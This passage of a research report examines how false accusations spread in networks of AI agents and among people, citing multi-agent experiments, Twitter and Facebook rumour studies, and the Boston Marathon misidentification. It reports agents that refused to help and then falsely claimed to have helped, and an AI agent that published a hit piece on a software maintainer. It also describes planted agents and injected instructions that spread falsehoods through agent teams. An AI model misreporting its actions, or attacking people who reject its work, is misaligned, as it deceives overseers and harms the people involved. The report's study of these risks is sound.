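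Zhu and colleagues also let donors publish their own account of what they had done, which would let an innocent agent defend itself. DeepSeek-V3.1 in reasoning mode still helped every time, and o4-mini helped 94% of the time. But Llama 4 Maverick's rate of helping fell from 94% to 15%, and Qwen3-235B's fell from 69% to zero. Both often refused to help and then claimed to have helped. Other agents have little reason to believe an accused agent's denial if guilty agents are just as likely to deny what they did.

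### Why did the results differ?

The Microsoft platform and ALIGN differed in several ways that could explain why false accusations seemed to do better on the platform.

| | Microsoft's platform | ALIGN |
|---|---|---|
| Accusation | Vague suspicious behaviour | A specific refusal to help |
| Accuser | A trusted agent | Two agents that always refused to help |
| Number of messages | One agent could comment 108 times | One message about each donor's act |
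| Other reports about the target | None described | Regular reports from other recipients |
| Outcome measured | Comments and votes | Earnings |

The attackers in ALIGN were easier to discredit because they refused everyone. No pair meets twice, so a donor has no earlier dealings with a recipient to judge it by, but it can distrust an accuser that has refused or slandered it.

This protection may depend on how widely the attackers lie. When they slander everyone, each ordinary agent they deal with can discover the lie. If an attacker helped others and lied about only one target, only that target would have direct evidence of the lie. The trusted agent that made the accusation on Microsoft's platform was closer to this second kind of accuser.

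ALIGN also regularly produces evidence in the target's favour. In the standard game, each agent acts as donor four times. Two of the eight other agents are attackers, so on average one of the four recipients is an attacker, and the log contains about three truthful reports for each false one. Each act produces only one message, so the attackers cannot outnumber the truthful reports by repeating false ones. On Microsoft's platform, by contrast, the accuser wrote more than a third of the comments in the thread, and the charge of suspicious behaviour was vague, with no particular event that other agents could confirm or deny.

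Zhu and colleagues attribute part of ALIGN's success to its use of ordinary language. When they limited recipients to a signal of 0 or 1 with an agreed meaning, Qwen3-235B's rate of helping fell from 69% to 36% and Kimi K2's from 73% to 56%, although some models did as well as before. But the agents on Microsoft's platform could also write freely, and some invented evidence, so detailed messages help only if readers can check them.

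The contrast may also be smaller than it looks, because one study counted comments and votes and the other measured earnings. An agent that joined the pile-on might still have traded with the target, and an agent in ALIGN might have refused an innocent partner without changing the overall result. The studies also used different models, so comparing them cannot show which difference mattered most.

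### When an accusation leaves the platform

In February 2026, an AI agent published a blog post accusing Scott Shambaugh of prejudice and insecurity. Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the plotting software Matplotlib, had rejected the agent's proposed change to the code. No researcher had staged the attack. Shambaugh gave his side in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), and the agent later apologised. The news site Ars Technica covered the dispute in an article that attributed fabricated, AI-generated quotations to him, and then retracted it.

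The accusation spread from a software project to the wider web, and some readers sided with the agent. Shambaugh worried that an employer's AI system might one day find the post and hold it against him. That would be a step towards exclusion, but he did not say it had happened.

*AI Gossip* (Krueger and Osler, 2025) discusses the case of Kevin Roose, a journalist who published a disturbing conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Other companies' chatbots later described him in hostile terms, probably because they had absorbed online coverage of the episode, which would not have required the chatbots to message each other. The case shows that a negative portrayal can reappear in other companies' systems, but not that those systems refused to deal with Roose. The paper also argues that gossip between chatbots could become more exaggerated as it spreads, because the social norms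 that restrain human gossips would not apply.

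## How readily do language models follow each other, and do they recover?

In controlled experiments, researchers can measure how much agents influence each other by running the same models with and without showing them each other's choices, a comparison that the incidents described so far don't allow. In the experiments below, agents recommended songs, answered factual questions, shared posts or chose between opinions. None were asked to judge another agent, so applying the results to accusations is an inference.

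### Forty-eight songs in separate worlds

In 2006, Salganik, Dodds and Watts published the Music Lab experiment. Visitors to an online market could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw nothing about other people's choices. The rest entered one of eight separate "worlds", where they saw how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Every world had the same songs and started with zero downloads, so large differences between worlds were a sign of imitation.

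In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) repeated this with 13 language models. They generated 48 new songs, so that they were unlikely to be in any model's training data. Each agent had an age, a gender, a country and favourite genres. It saw the 48 titles, picked four songs, read the lyrics instead of listening, and decided whether to recommend each one.

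For each model, 1,440 agents chose without seeing any recommendations. Another 5,760, split into eight worlds of 720, chose under weak influence. They acted one after another and saw how many recommendations each song had received so far, with the titles in random order. A further 5,760 chose under strong influence, where the songs were also sorted from most to least recommended. The whole experiment used 168,480 agents.

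The main measure of herding was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the recommendations in a world with those of the independent agents. If *p*ᵢ is song *i*'s share of all recommendations in a world with influence, and *q*ᵢ is its share among the independent agents, the divergence is

*D* = *p*₁ log(*p*₁/*q*₁) + *p*₂ log(*p*₂/*q*₂) + … + *p*₄₈ log(*p*₄₈/*q*₄₈)

*D* is zero if all the shares match. If independent agents like two songs equally, *D* is 0.02 when one song gets 60% of the recommendations and 0.37 when it gets 90% (with natural logarithms).

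On average, the models diverged about nine times as much as people under weak influence and four times as much under strong influence. The gap narrowed because people herded much more when the list was in order of popularity. But under strong influence, GPT-5 diverged about as much as people did, while Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, diverged more than eight times as much.

Early choices had lasting effects. The table shows how strongly a song's popularity correlated with its share among independent agents and with its share among the first 30 agents in the same world. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect prediction.

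| Group | Weak influence: independent agents | Weak influence: first 30 | Strong influence: independent agents | Strong influence: first 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.74 | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Average of 5 reasoning models | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Average of 8 other models | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
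| Gemma 3 4B | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.12 | 1.00 |

In the Gemma 3 4B worlds with strong influence, the first 30 agents almost completely determined the ranking, and the other 690 copied it with little regard for the songs.

### Whether the later agents put it right

To test for self-correction, Hashemi and colleagues split the recommendations in each world into an earlier and a later half and compared each half with the independent ranking. They did the same with the original Music Lab downloads. Among people, the later half was closer to the independent ranking in 15 of 16 worlds. The average correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.77 under weak influence and from 0.58 to 0.66 under strong influence. Among the language models, some worlds moved closer and others moved away, and the average change under strong influence was close to zero.

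The models might still have corrected themselves in a longer run, and groups that had hardly strayed, such as those of GPT-5, had less to correct. But in most of the other groups, an early mistake had a good chance of lasting through all 720 agents.

The design included a version of the hot stove effect, since an agent could not recommend a song whose lyrics it had not picked to read. When agents could read 12 songs instead of four, average divergence under strong influence fell from 1.19 to 0.75. Part of this fall is arithmetic, because twelve different picks cannot be as concentrated as four. The fall also fits the idea that agents herd less if they look at more options themselves. The courier is worse off than an unpopular song, because a customer can read lyrics without risk but has to risk a parcel to test a courier.

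The comparison with people is rough because people heard real recordings, downloaded songs for themselves and chose how many to try. Under weak influence, they also saw a grid instead of a list. Hashemi and colleagues therefore call the human figures a qualitative benchmark and say that a matched experiment with people is still needed. One difference may have made the gap look too small, because people tend to pick from the top of any list, and this habit probably explains some of their apparent herding under strong influence.

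The agents also had nothing to gain from a good recommendation or lose from a bad one, and there was no correct song to choose. An agent that could lose a valuable parcel might check more carefully, or it might follow the others more closely to be safe.

### What agents say and what they answer in private

In *Believed but Not Said*, Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026) had ten agents running on the same model discuss one factual question for 16 rounds. Each agent spoke once a round and could see the previous five rounds. In some discussions, one or three of the ten kept arguing for a plausible false answer, such as that Muriel Spark wrote *The Kraken Wakes*, a novel by John Wyndham. Nobody warned the other agents or asked them to check facts.

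After every round, the researchers asked each ordinary agent the question in a separate call hidden from the other agents. Another model labelled what the agent had said in the discussion as endorsing, rejecting, hedging on or ignoring the false answer. The researchers could then compare each agent's public statements with its private answer.

Without a planted agent, 0.6% of the ordinary agents ended with the false answer. With one planted agent, 44.8% did, or about four of the other nine, and with three, 60.5% did. These figures are averages over six models and three sets of questions. The results with one planted agent ranged from 19% to 74%.

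Most of the agents that came to accept the false answer did not say so publicly. In discussions with three planted agents, the ordinary agents gave the false answer in private after 51.6% of their turns but endorsed it in public in only 19.7%. This is the opposite of the reputational cascades that Kuran and Sunstein describe, where people condemn in public and doubt in private. If agents treated accusations in the same way, the courier could lose most of his customers even if few of them criticized him in the discussion. A count of hostile comments, like the one from Microsoft's platform, could then miss many agents that believed the accusation.

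The private question asked agents to use both their own knowledge and the discussion, so an agent might have been summarizing what others said. To check this, Huang and colleagues went back to the final round and asked the same agents for their own view. The share giving the false answer fell only from 58.8% to 53.1%. But the agents could still see the discussion, so the test does not show whether they would have kept giving the false answer without it.

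Being in a larger group gave ordinary agents little protection. When one planted agent faced a single ordinary agent, the ordinary agent ended with the false answer 45.6% of the time. In groups of ten, the figure on the same questions was 39.3%, not a statistically significant difference. One reason is that agents that still had the right answer did not always defend it. With three planted agents, they rejected the false answer in only 61.9% of their turns.

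Agents that switched to the false answer also seemed to lead others to switch. In a given round, an ordinary agent had a 9% chance of switching if none of its ordinary peers had, and a 66% chance if at least five had. Some of this increase may come from the questions, since an especially tempting false answer makes both an agent and its peers more likely to switch. About 80% of the eventual damage had occurred by the fourth round, and agents rarely switched back.

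### When a small start dies out and when it takes over

A mistake grows if agents pass it on faster than they drop it. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, express this as a condition for the first few rounds:

*t* × *ρ* > *r*

Here *t* is the chance that one agent's message leads a reader to rely on the mistake, and *r* is the chance that an agent relying on the mistake stops doing so in a given round. The spectral radius *ρ* measures how strongly the network's links feed back into each other, and it equals *k* if every agent reads *k* others.

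Suppose *t* is 10% and *r* is 20% among our twelve traders. The number who rely on a false report shrinks by about 10% a round if each trader reads one other, and grows by about 10% a round if each reads three. If the other eleven exchange messages only with the baker, the average trader reads fewer than two others, but the number still grows by about 13% a round because *ρ* is the square root of 11, or about 3.3. A hub like the baker can therefore keep a false report spreading even when most agents have only one contact.

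In six popular systems for teams of AI agents, Xie and colleagues planted an outdated notice about a data source in the first agent's instructions. In five of them, every agent ended up relying on the notice, even in some teams that included a reviewer. In two systems with a central coordinator, a mistake planted in the coordinator reached all the agents, but one planted in an ordinary worker reached only 10% of agents in one system and 16% in the other.

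The notice was plausible and came as an official instruction, so the agents had less reason to doubt it than to doubt an accusation from a stranger. The condition also has a gap, because in a chain where messages only move forwards, *ρ* is zero but a mistake can still reach the end.

### Predicting a cascade from one agent

The growth condition treats every message as equally persuasive, but an agent may respond differently to the first sharer it sees than to the fifth. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, measured this by telling a small model, Mistral 7B, that *m* of the *k* accounts it followed supported a political post, then asking whether it would share the post. They asked 200 times for each combination of *m* and *k*.

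An agent's chance of sharing a post depended on more than the proportion of its contacts who had shared it. An agent that saw 2 of 10 contacts share a post had at most a 1% chance of sharing it, but one that saw 20 of 100 do so had a 20% to 94% chance, depending on the post.

In their simulations, an agent decides again whenever another contact shares the post. If *f*₁ is its chance of sharing after one contact has done so, *f*₂ after two, and so on, the chance that it has shared by the time *m* contacts have is

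1 − (1 − *f*₁)(1 − *f*₂) … (1 − *f*ₘ)

An agent with a 10% chance of sharing a post at the first exposure, 30% at the second and 50% at the third would share it by the third exposure 68.5% of the time. Baumann and Starnini combined these measurements with an existing theory of cascades on networks. Their predictions closely matched full simulations with 1,000 agents, including how many agents had to start a post for it to reach at least half of the network. When they ignored the number of contacts and used an average response, the predictions were often badly wrong.

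Whether a post could spread from a small start depended on how agents reacted to a single sharer. When one of an agent's three contacts had shared a post saying that everybody should have the right to own a gun, the agent passed it on 82% of the time. Agents in the same position passed on each of the other three posts at most 23% of the time. If every agent had three contacts, each new sharer would expose two more agents. The gun post would then produce about 1.6 new sharers per sharer and spread, while the others would produce fewer than 0.5 and die out.

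Contacts were spread less evenly in the simulated networks, and well-connected agents mostly ignored a single sharer. Where agents had two contacts on average, the gun post reached half the network when about 3% of agents shared it at the start. The reach of the other posts grew only gradually as the share of initial sharers rose. Where agents had five contacts on average, the four posts needed between 6 and 21% of agents to share them at the start.

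If accusations behave the same way, one accuser could be enough to spread a charge that agents repeat after hearing it once, while a less convincing charge would need many accusers at the same time. But the agents in these simulations could not take back a post, and their instructions were to maximize engagement, which probably made them more likely to share.

### When a group stays stuck

Even if a false accuser leaves, the group may not return to its earlier view. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, studied this with nine models and 100 pairs of opposing opinions. They repeatedly picked one agent from a group, usually of 50, told it what the others thought and asked which opinion it supported. Its chance of choosing the first opinion closely followed the formula

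*P* = ½ [1 + tanh(β(*m* + *h*))]

where *m* is the share of agents supporting the first opinion minus the share supporting the second, β is the pull of the majority, and *h* is the agent's own leaning towards the first opinion. The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1.

A group can stay on the side its members do not prefer if β is large enough and *h* is small enough. Suppose β is 2. Agents that would choose their preferred side 60% of the time in an evenly split group will choose it only 3% of the time when everyone else is on the other side. A large group of these agents that starts on the other side will stay there, with about 96% choosing the side they do not prefer. Agents that would choose their preferred side 83% of the time in an evenly split group will choose it 8% of the time against a unanimous majority, which is enough for the group to recover. The group recovers if agents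 would choose their preferred side more than about 74% of the time when evenly split.

De Marzo and colleagues found that groups of Gemma 3 27B or Gemini agents can get stuck on about 60% of the opinion pairs, and groups of ChatGPT agents on 30%. They also added stubborn agents to a group of 50 and later removed them. On a question about gender, 35 stubborn agents moved the group to the opposite view, and the group kept that view after they were removed. On renewable versus non-renewable energy, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect.

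By analogy, a network should be more likely to recover from a lie about an agent its members know well than from a lie about a newcomer. But the formula leaves out memory and new evidence, and 35 stubborn agents among 85 would be a large conspiracy.

### Where the stubborn agents sit

Fewer stubborn agents are needed if they occupy the right positions in the network. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) simulated 10,000 agents that earn points when they choose the same word as a partner. The agents followed response rules taken from four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. Once all the agents had settled on one word, some began to insist on another.

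| Position of the insistent agents | Share needed in a network with large hubs | Share needed in a more even network |
|---|---|---|
| Best-connected agents | 3% | 6% |
| Random agents | 16% | 13% |
| Least-connected agents | 35% | 15% |

These are medians, and the results varied widely with the model and the pair of words. Passaro and colleagues cite a figure of 25% from experiments with people. The goal in this game is to match one's partner, and neither word is correct, so the game most closely resembles exclusion when traders mainly want to treat the courier as everyone else does.

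Denser networks of agents were more accurate on average in *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Han, Tan and colleagues, 2026), which had seven agents decide whether 448 real-world claims were true. The paper also warns that denser networks raise the risk of confident agreement on a wrong answer. When GPT-4o agents simply read their neighbours' answers, those with two neighbours took 6.9 rounds to agree and were right 71% of the time, while those with six took 5.0 rounds and were right 76% of the time. Extra links help when most agents start with good evidence, but they also leave less time to catch a mistake when the first answers are wrong.

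### Do more capable models follow less?

In the song experiment, Hashemi and colleagues compared herding with each model's score on an index of general ability. Under strong influence, the more capable models diverged much less, with a rank correlation of −0.85. Under weak influence, the correlation was −0.55, just short of statistical significance. Models that do not reason before they answer diverged 2.4 times as much as reasoning models under weak influence and 3.2 times as much under strong influence. But less herding did not guarantee that a group would correct the mistakes it still made.

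Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues (2026) found no such simple pattern when they tested seven models in pairs in *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models*. Each model classified a text, then saw the opposite answer from another model, with an explanation, and decided again. Neither larger models nor models that answered consistently on their own were reliably more persuasive or harder to persuade. Gemma 3 27B gave the same answer in all ten attempts on 99.95% of the texts in a sarcasm test, yet it was the model most easily swayed by a peer.

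Knowing the answer did not reliably protect a model either. In one of Huang and colleagues' question sets, Tencent's HY3 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B both knew 85% of the answers beforehand. With three planted agents, HY3 gave up 25% of the answers it knew and GPT-OSS-120B gave up 80%. Across all the questions, GPT-OSS-120B was the most resistant model after one round and the least resistant after sixteen, so a short test can be misleading.

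These findings may be compatible, because size, knowledge and consistency are not the same as general ability. The type of influence also differed, since a recommendation count gives no reasons, whereas the agents in the other two experiments argued for their answers. A capable model may ignore a number more readily than a good argument for something false.

The most capable models in the song experiment were Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5, and the best models of late 2026 are considerably stronger. If the trend continues, they should herd less when they choose songs. Hashemi and colleagues expect less herding on simple tasks but warn that harder tasks, discussion and social pressure could make even capable models more likely to follow others. Most of the other experiments used small or older models, so their figures probably overstate how easily today's best models would follow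 others in the same tests.

Many networks will also mix strong and weak models, as Microsoft's platform did. Laustsen and colleagues found that a small model can overturn the judgment of a much larger one, and that how far a model shifts depends more on its own susceptibility than on which model is persuading it. The effect of mixing was also hard to predict. Llama 3.3 70B was easier to sway when it faced other models than when it faced a copy of itself, while GPT-OSS-20B was harder to sway.

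## How far do false accusations and rumours spread among people?

The largest studies of how rumours spread among people use social media, where platforms record every repost. Most of these rumours are news stories, hoaxes and chain letters, and few of the studies focus on accusations against one person. The records also show only that people passed a story on, not whether anyone believed it or refused to deal with someone because of it.

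A post and all its reposts form a *tree*, with the original post at the root. Many researchers also call this a cascade, but this report keeps the two terms separate because the people in a tree may well be following their own judgment.

### True and false stories on Twitter

In *The spread of true and false news online*, Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018) analysed about 126,000 retweet cascades, each consisting of a post and all its retweets, that some 3 million Twitter users produced between 2006 and 2017. They found the cascades by searching for replies that linked to one of six fact-checking organizations and tracing each reply to the post it answered. The six organizations agreed on 95 to 98% of the verdicts.

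On Twitter, false stories spread further and faster than true ones. True stories rarely reached more than 1,000 people, while the top 1% of retweet cascades for false stories routinely reached between 1,000 and 100,000. True stories took about six times as long to reach 1,500 people. Their retweet chains never exceeded 10 steps, while the longest chains for false stories had more than 19.

False stories spread further than true ones even though the people who spread them had fewer followers and used Twitter less. After adjusting for such differences, Vosoughi and colleagues estimated that a false story was 70% more likely to be retweeted than a true one. The pattern held when they removed automated accounts. It also held in a second sample of 13,240 retweet trees, which no fact-checker had examined and three students checked for the study.

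False stories were also less like the posts users had seen in the previous 60 days, and they drew more replies expressing surprise and disgust. Vosoughi and colleagues don't claim that novelty caused the retweets. If it did contribute, an accusation against a courier with a spotless record might spread more easily than one against a known cheat, because it would be more surprising.

### Size, shape and readiness to share

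A tree with more people in it is usually also deeper and broader. Juul and Ugander (2021), in *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size*, therefore used the same Twitter data to compare true and false trees of equal size, and the differences in shape disappeared. Differences remained when they compared videos, pictures, news and petitions this way, so the method can detect them where they exist.

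A simple model explains why equal-sized trees might look alike. Juul, Strogatz and Ugander, in *What does who-infected-who tell us about contagion?*, consider a process in which each step either adds a new sharer or makes an existing one lose interest. A tree of four people always takes three additions and four losses of interest. If *p* is the chance that the next step is an addition, the probability of any particular tree of four is

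*p*³(1 − *p*)⁴ × a number that does not depend on *p*

A more contagious story has a higher *p* and produces large trees more often. But among trees of exactly four people, *p* cancels out, so the proportion with each shape doesn't depend on how contagious the story is.

Small differences in readiness to share can produce large differences in reach. Suppose each person who shares a true story leads 0.5 others to share it on average, and the figure for a false story is 70% higher, or 0.85. If one person starts each story, the average number of sharers, including that person, is 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2 for the true story and 1/(1 − 0.85) ≈ 6.7 for the false one. Ten steps from the start, the false story has about 200 times as many sharers on average.

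These results suggest that a story's spread depends on how willing each person is to repeat it, rather than on a special route that only falsehoods take. In Stanford Engineering's *How do you beat fake news?*, Ugander argues that restraining well-connected accounts or flagging long chains would slow true and false news equally. Likewise, if a false rumour about the courier and an accurate warning about the roofer had reached the same number of people, the traders could not tell which was false by looking at who told whom.

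The data on shape are less reliable, however, because Twitter's records credit every retweet to the original post, even if the user saw it through someone else. Vosoughi and colleagues had to infer the path, and assumed that nobody retweets an account they don't follow. DeVerna, Pierri and colleagues (2024), in *Information diffusion assumptions can distort our understanding of social network dynamics*, rebuilt the trees under other plausible assumptions. For trees of more than about 100 people, the new versions typically shared less than a third of their links with the old ones. The lengths of the chains are therefore uncertain, but the number of people in each tree and the time it took to grow do not depend on the path.

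DeVerna and colleagues also found that crediting the original poster hides the influence of people who pass messages on. In a sample of Twitter posts from the 2022 US midterm elections, they listed the most influential 5% of accounts with and without reconstructing the paths by which posts spread. Of the accounts on either list, only about 10% were on both. A provenance record that names only the baker would similarly omit the printer, who may have brought the story to most of its audience.

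Facebook's data avoid part of this problem because they show whose post a user clicked to share. González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues (2024), in *The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook*, studied posts by American adults around the 2020 election. Posts that fact-checkers had rated false spread more slowly than others. Among posts with at least 100 reshares, the false ones averaged 682 reshares, compared with 919 for all posts. False posts travelled through longer chains, even compared with other posts with the same number of reshares. This differs from what Juul and Ugander found on Twitter.

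González-Bailón and colleagues think Facebook's rules explain much of this. The company reduced the visibility of pages and groups that repeatedly posted false claims, but not of ordinary users, who could still pass such claims from friend to friend. The comparison also differs from the Twitter one. Fact-checkers rated only about 2,000 of the large trees true, so the researchers compared false posts with everything else on the site, most of which nobody had checked. Together, the two studies give little support to a general law that falsehood travels faster than truth.

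### Most stories go almost nowhere

The large trees are rare. DeVerna and colleagues report that about two thirds of the roughly 126,000 Twitter trees (84,221) had no retweets. Among the trees with at least one retweet and complete data, 31% had only one.

González-Bailón and colleagues counted about a billion Facebook posts reshared at least once. Only 1.2% reached 100 reshares, but these received 54.5% of all views. On average, each got about 99 times as many views as a post with fewer reshares.

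The average reach of false accusations is a poor guide to the risk that one target faces. Suppose the average is ten people. If every accusation reaches ten people, each target may lose a few customers. If 99 out of 100 reach nobody and the other one reaches 1,000, most targets notice nothing and one in a hundred may be ruined. The danger is greater for someone who attracts many accusations. If each has a 1% chance of reaching 1,000 people and they spread independently, the chance that at least one of fifty does so is 39%.

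A small tree can still do considerable harm. The courier has only eleven possible customers, so ten retellings of the baker's story would reach all of them. On Facebook, a tree that size would fall far below the 100 reshares that González-Bailón and colleagues needed to examine a post individually. Data from large platforms can show how rarely an accusation becomes famous, but they are much less useful for estimating how often one reaches everyone who matters to its target.

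### When someone posts a correction

In *Rumor Cascades*, Friggeri, Adamic and colleagues (2014) followed rumours that spread as photos on Facebook. They searched comments from July and August 2013 for links to Snopes, a website that investigates rumours, and found 16,672 sharing trees with 62 million shares in total. Large trees were more likely to attract such a comment, so the researchers also estimated how many small ones they had missed.

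True rumours in this study averaged 163 shares per upload, compared with 108 for false ones. But people uploaded false rumours much more often, and these made up 62% of the trees. Vosoughi and colleagues object that the sample was small and predated the rise of false news after 2013, and that more shares do not necessarily mean deeper or faster spread.

Friggeri and colleagues also used the Snopes links to see what people did after a public correction. Users were 4.4 times as likely to delete their repost of a false rumour if someone had commented with a link. Further sharing from that repost peaked in the ten minutes before the link appeared and then fell.

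But the rumour as a whole usually kept spreading. Only about one in 290 shares of a false rumour received a link, so most people who passed it on never got a correction on their own post. Even when a repost got a link within a day, 52% of the further shares from it came after the link. Later readers may have missed the comment or ignored it. In the courier's case, the printer might withdraw the story after seeing the delivery slip, but the five traders who heard it from the printer would not see the slip.

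The researchers did not assign the links at random, so part of the difference in deletions may have other causes. For example, people whose friends post corrections may be quicker to delete things anyway. More recently, *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* also reported sizable drops in engagement after notes from other users appeared on misleading posts.

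Rumours could also return after months of hardly being shared. In 2011, a message claiming that Facebook would soon charge its users spread in two waves, and people posted 12.7 million copies. They posted only about 5,000 copies of serious messages explaining the hoax, but 8.6 million copies of the three most popular parodies. The parodies were funny and easy to pass on. It would be harder to make a correction about a missing parcel like that.

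### A planted vote on a comment

None of these records can show how a story would have fared if its first audience had reacted differently. To find out, researchers need to change the first reaction at random. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor did this in *Social Influence Bias* (2013), on a news site where users vote comments up or down. The experiment covered 101,281 comments over five months, according to MIT News' *How online ratings affect your judgment*. The researchers randomly gave some comments an up-vote and others a down-vote, and left the rest alone for comparison.

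A single planted up-vote on a comment made further positive votes 32% more likely and raised the comment's final score by 25% on average. A planted down-vote had no such lasting effect. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, explains that some users followed it while others voted the comment back up, so the two reactions cancelled out in the long run.

In this setting, false praise grew but false criticism did not, which counts against a general rule that bad reports snowball. This pattern would help the roofer more than it would hurt the courier. A cheat who arranged a few favourable early reviews could benefit from them long afterwards.

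The courier has less protection than a comment, however, because a customer has no easy way to judge him, whereas a reader can judge a comment by reading a few lines. Users of the site also tended to vote comments up, which would help repair a low score. Unlike a down-vote, which is only a number, an accusation comes with a story that may be surprising or disgusting enough to repeat.

The cancellation is also an average over many comments, so some may have ended with lower scores than they deserved and others with higher ones. The published summaries do not give the share of comments that never recovered, which would be more useful for assessing wrongful exclusion.

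### The wrong suspect in Boston

One well-known false accusation went through many of these stages in a single night. On 15 April 2013, two bombs exploded near the finish line of the Boston Marathon. Three days later, the FBI published photographs of two unnamed suspects and asked the public for help. Reddit and Twitter users thought that one of them looked like Sunil Tripathi, a Brown University student who had been missing since March. His family had been circulating his picture.

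Such a resemblance is weak evidence. Suppose that only one young man in 10,000 looks enough like a blurred photograph to convince strangers, and that 200,000 young men live in the region. About twenty innocent men would match, so even if the suspect was among the 200,000, the chance that any one match was the right man would be about 5%. Tripathi's disappearance drew attention to him, but it was little evidence that he was involved in the attack.

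The accusation grew much stronger in the early hours of 19 April, while police were chasing the real suspects. Many people were listening to police radio online, and a Twitter user wrote that officers had just named Tripathi. Journalists and accounts with large followings repeated the claim. Alexis Madrigal, a reporter at *The Atlantic*, later traced these posts and did not find Tripathi's name in the radio recordings.

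Readers that night seemed to have two separate pieces of evidence, a likeness and a police identification. If whoever first misheard or invented the radio message had already seen the talk about the photographs, the second piece may have come from the first. The reposts added no new observations, but each one made another person appear to support the identification.

Within hours, news organisations reported that the suspects were instead two brothers, Tamerlan and Dzhokhar Tsarnaev. Many users withdrew their posts, and Reddit apologised to Tripathi's family. On 23 April, someone from Brown University's rowing team spotted his body in a river in Providence. He had no part in the bombing and never had a chance to answer the accusation. The abuse went to his relatives, who were still looking for him.

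Starbird, Maddock and colleagues (2014), in *Rumors, False Flags, and Digital Vigilantes*, examined this and two other false rumours in Twitter messages about the attack. They found that corrections appeared but spread much less than the false claims. In this case, police found decisive evidence almost immediately, and the real culprit was named on national television the next morning. Most people who are falsely accused cannot count on being cleared so quickly and publicly.

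### Gossip among players who can refuse to help

Records of online rumours rarely show how an accusation harms its target. Experiments with cooperation games come closer to showing this, because players who hear gossip must decide whether to help or trust the person it is about.

In *Gossip as an alternative for direct observation in games of indirect reciprocity* (Sommerfeld, Krambeck and colleagues, 2007), students wrote comments about how generous other players had been. Players were more likely to help someone after reading a positive comment about them than a negative one. The comments still had an effect when players could also see the decisions described, because players gave weight to other people's judgements as well as to the facts. A player could therefore lose help because of an unkind comment, even when others could see that the player had a good record.

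In *Will any gossip do?*, Fonseca and Peters (2018) concluded that gossip can promote trust without being perfectly accurate. They studied games in which one player decides how much to entrust to another. Similarly, cooperation survived many mistaken exclusions in the simulations by Giardini and Vilone.

The harm to individuals depends on whether the mistakes keep affecting the same people. Suppose one honest player in ten gets a false bad report, and nobody trusts a player with a bad report. If new, independent reports replace the old ones every round, an honest player is shut out of one round in ten on average, and only one in 100,000 would be shut out of all of the first five rounds. If the first report stays on file and nobody checks it, the average level of trust is the same, but one honest player in ten is shut out for the whole game.

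Exclusion can also improve behaviour when the target deserves it. In the experiment by Feinberg, Willer and Schultz, players voted out of a group went on to contribute about as much as those who had never been excluded. But they soon joined new groups, where they could prove themselves by contributing more. A generous player excluded by mistake would have had no fault to correct, and could only have hoped that the next group would judge him more by his actions than by what it had heard.

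## Does a correction restore a damaged reputation?

Suppose the neighbour hands over the missing parcel, and the baker announces that the courier delivered it after all. The courier gets his customers back only if the people who heard the accusation also hear the correction, believe it, and hire him again. If 60% of them hear the correction, 80% of those believe it, and 70% of the believers hire him again, he recovers only about a third of the customers he lost, because the three fractions multiply.

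### What a delay costs

A rumour that is still spreading gains believers while the correction is on its way. Suppose the number of people who have heard it starts at one and doubles every hour, until a correction reaches all of them at once, stops the spread and convinces a fixed share.

| Correction arrives after | People who have heard the rumour | Still believe it if the correction convinces 50% | Still believe it if the correction convinces 90% |
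|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 16 | 8 | 2 |
| 7 hours | 128 | 64 | 13 |
| 10 hours | 1,024 | 512 | 102 |

A correction that convinces 50% of believers after four hours leaves fewer believers than one that convinces 90% after seven. If both were sent at the same time, the more persuasive one would leave a fifth as many believers, but a delay of 2.3 hours cancels that advantage. Persuasiveness matters even less if the correction misses part of the audience. If it reaches only half of those who heard the rumour, it can at best halve the number of believers, which offsets one hour of delay.

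In a small network, the doubling soon stops. All twelve traders can hear a story within four rounds, and after that, delaying the correction further doesn't increase the number of traders who believe the story. The courier's recovery then depends on how many traders the correction reaches and how convincing it is.

Large platforms are closer to the first case. On X, formerly Twitter, users can propose a Community Note correcting a post. The site shows the note to everyone only after enough raters who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful, which takes time. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* estimated that a note cut later reposts by nearly half, but reposts over the post's whole life by only 11 to 12%. If both averages describe a typical post, about three quarters of the reposting happened before the note appeared. Still, a note on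 the original post reaches later readers more reliably than the links to Snopes that Facebook users left in comments on individual reposts.

### What people believe after a correction

People who hear a correction, and even accept it, often keep reasoning as if the original claim were partly true. Psychologists call this the *continued influence effect*. They first studied it with stories about events such as a fire. Readers were given an explanation of the cause and kept using it after it was withdrawn. One theory is that readers fail to fit the correction into their understanding of what happened. Another is that they remember the claim more easily than its correction.

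Two meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier experiments, give very different estimates of the size of the effect. *Debunking*, published in 2017 by Chan and colleagues, covers 52 samples with 6,878 participants. On average, corrections reduced belief in the misinformation by 1.14 to 1.33 standard deviations (*d*). But people who received a correction still believed the misinformation more than people who had never seen it, by 0.75 to 1.06 standard deviations. If beliefs follow a bell curve, the average corrected person believed the false claim more strongly than 77 to 86% of those who had never seen it.

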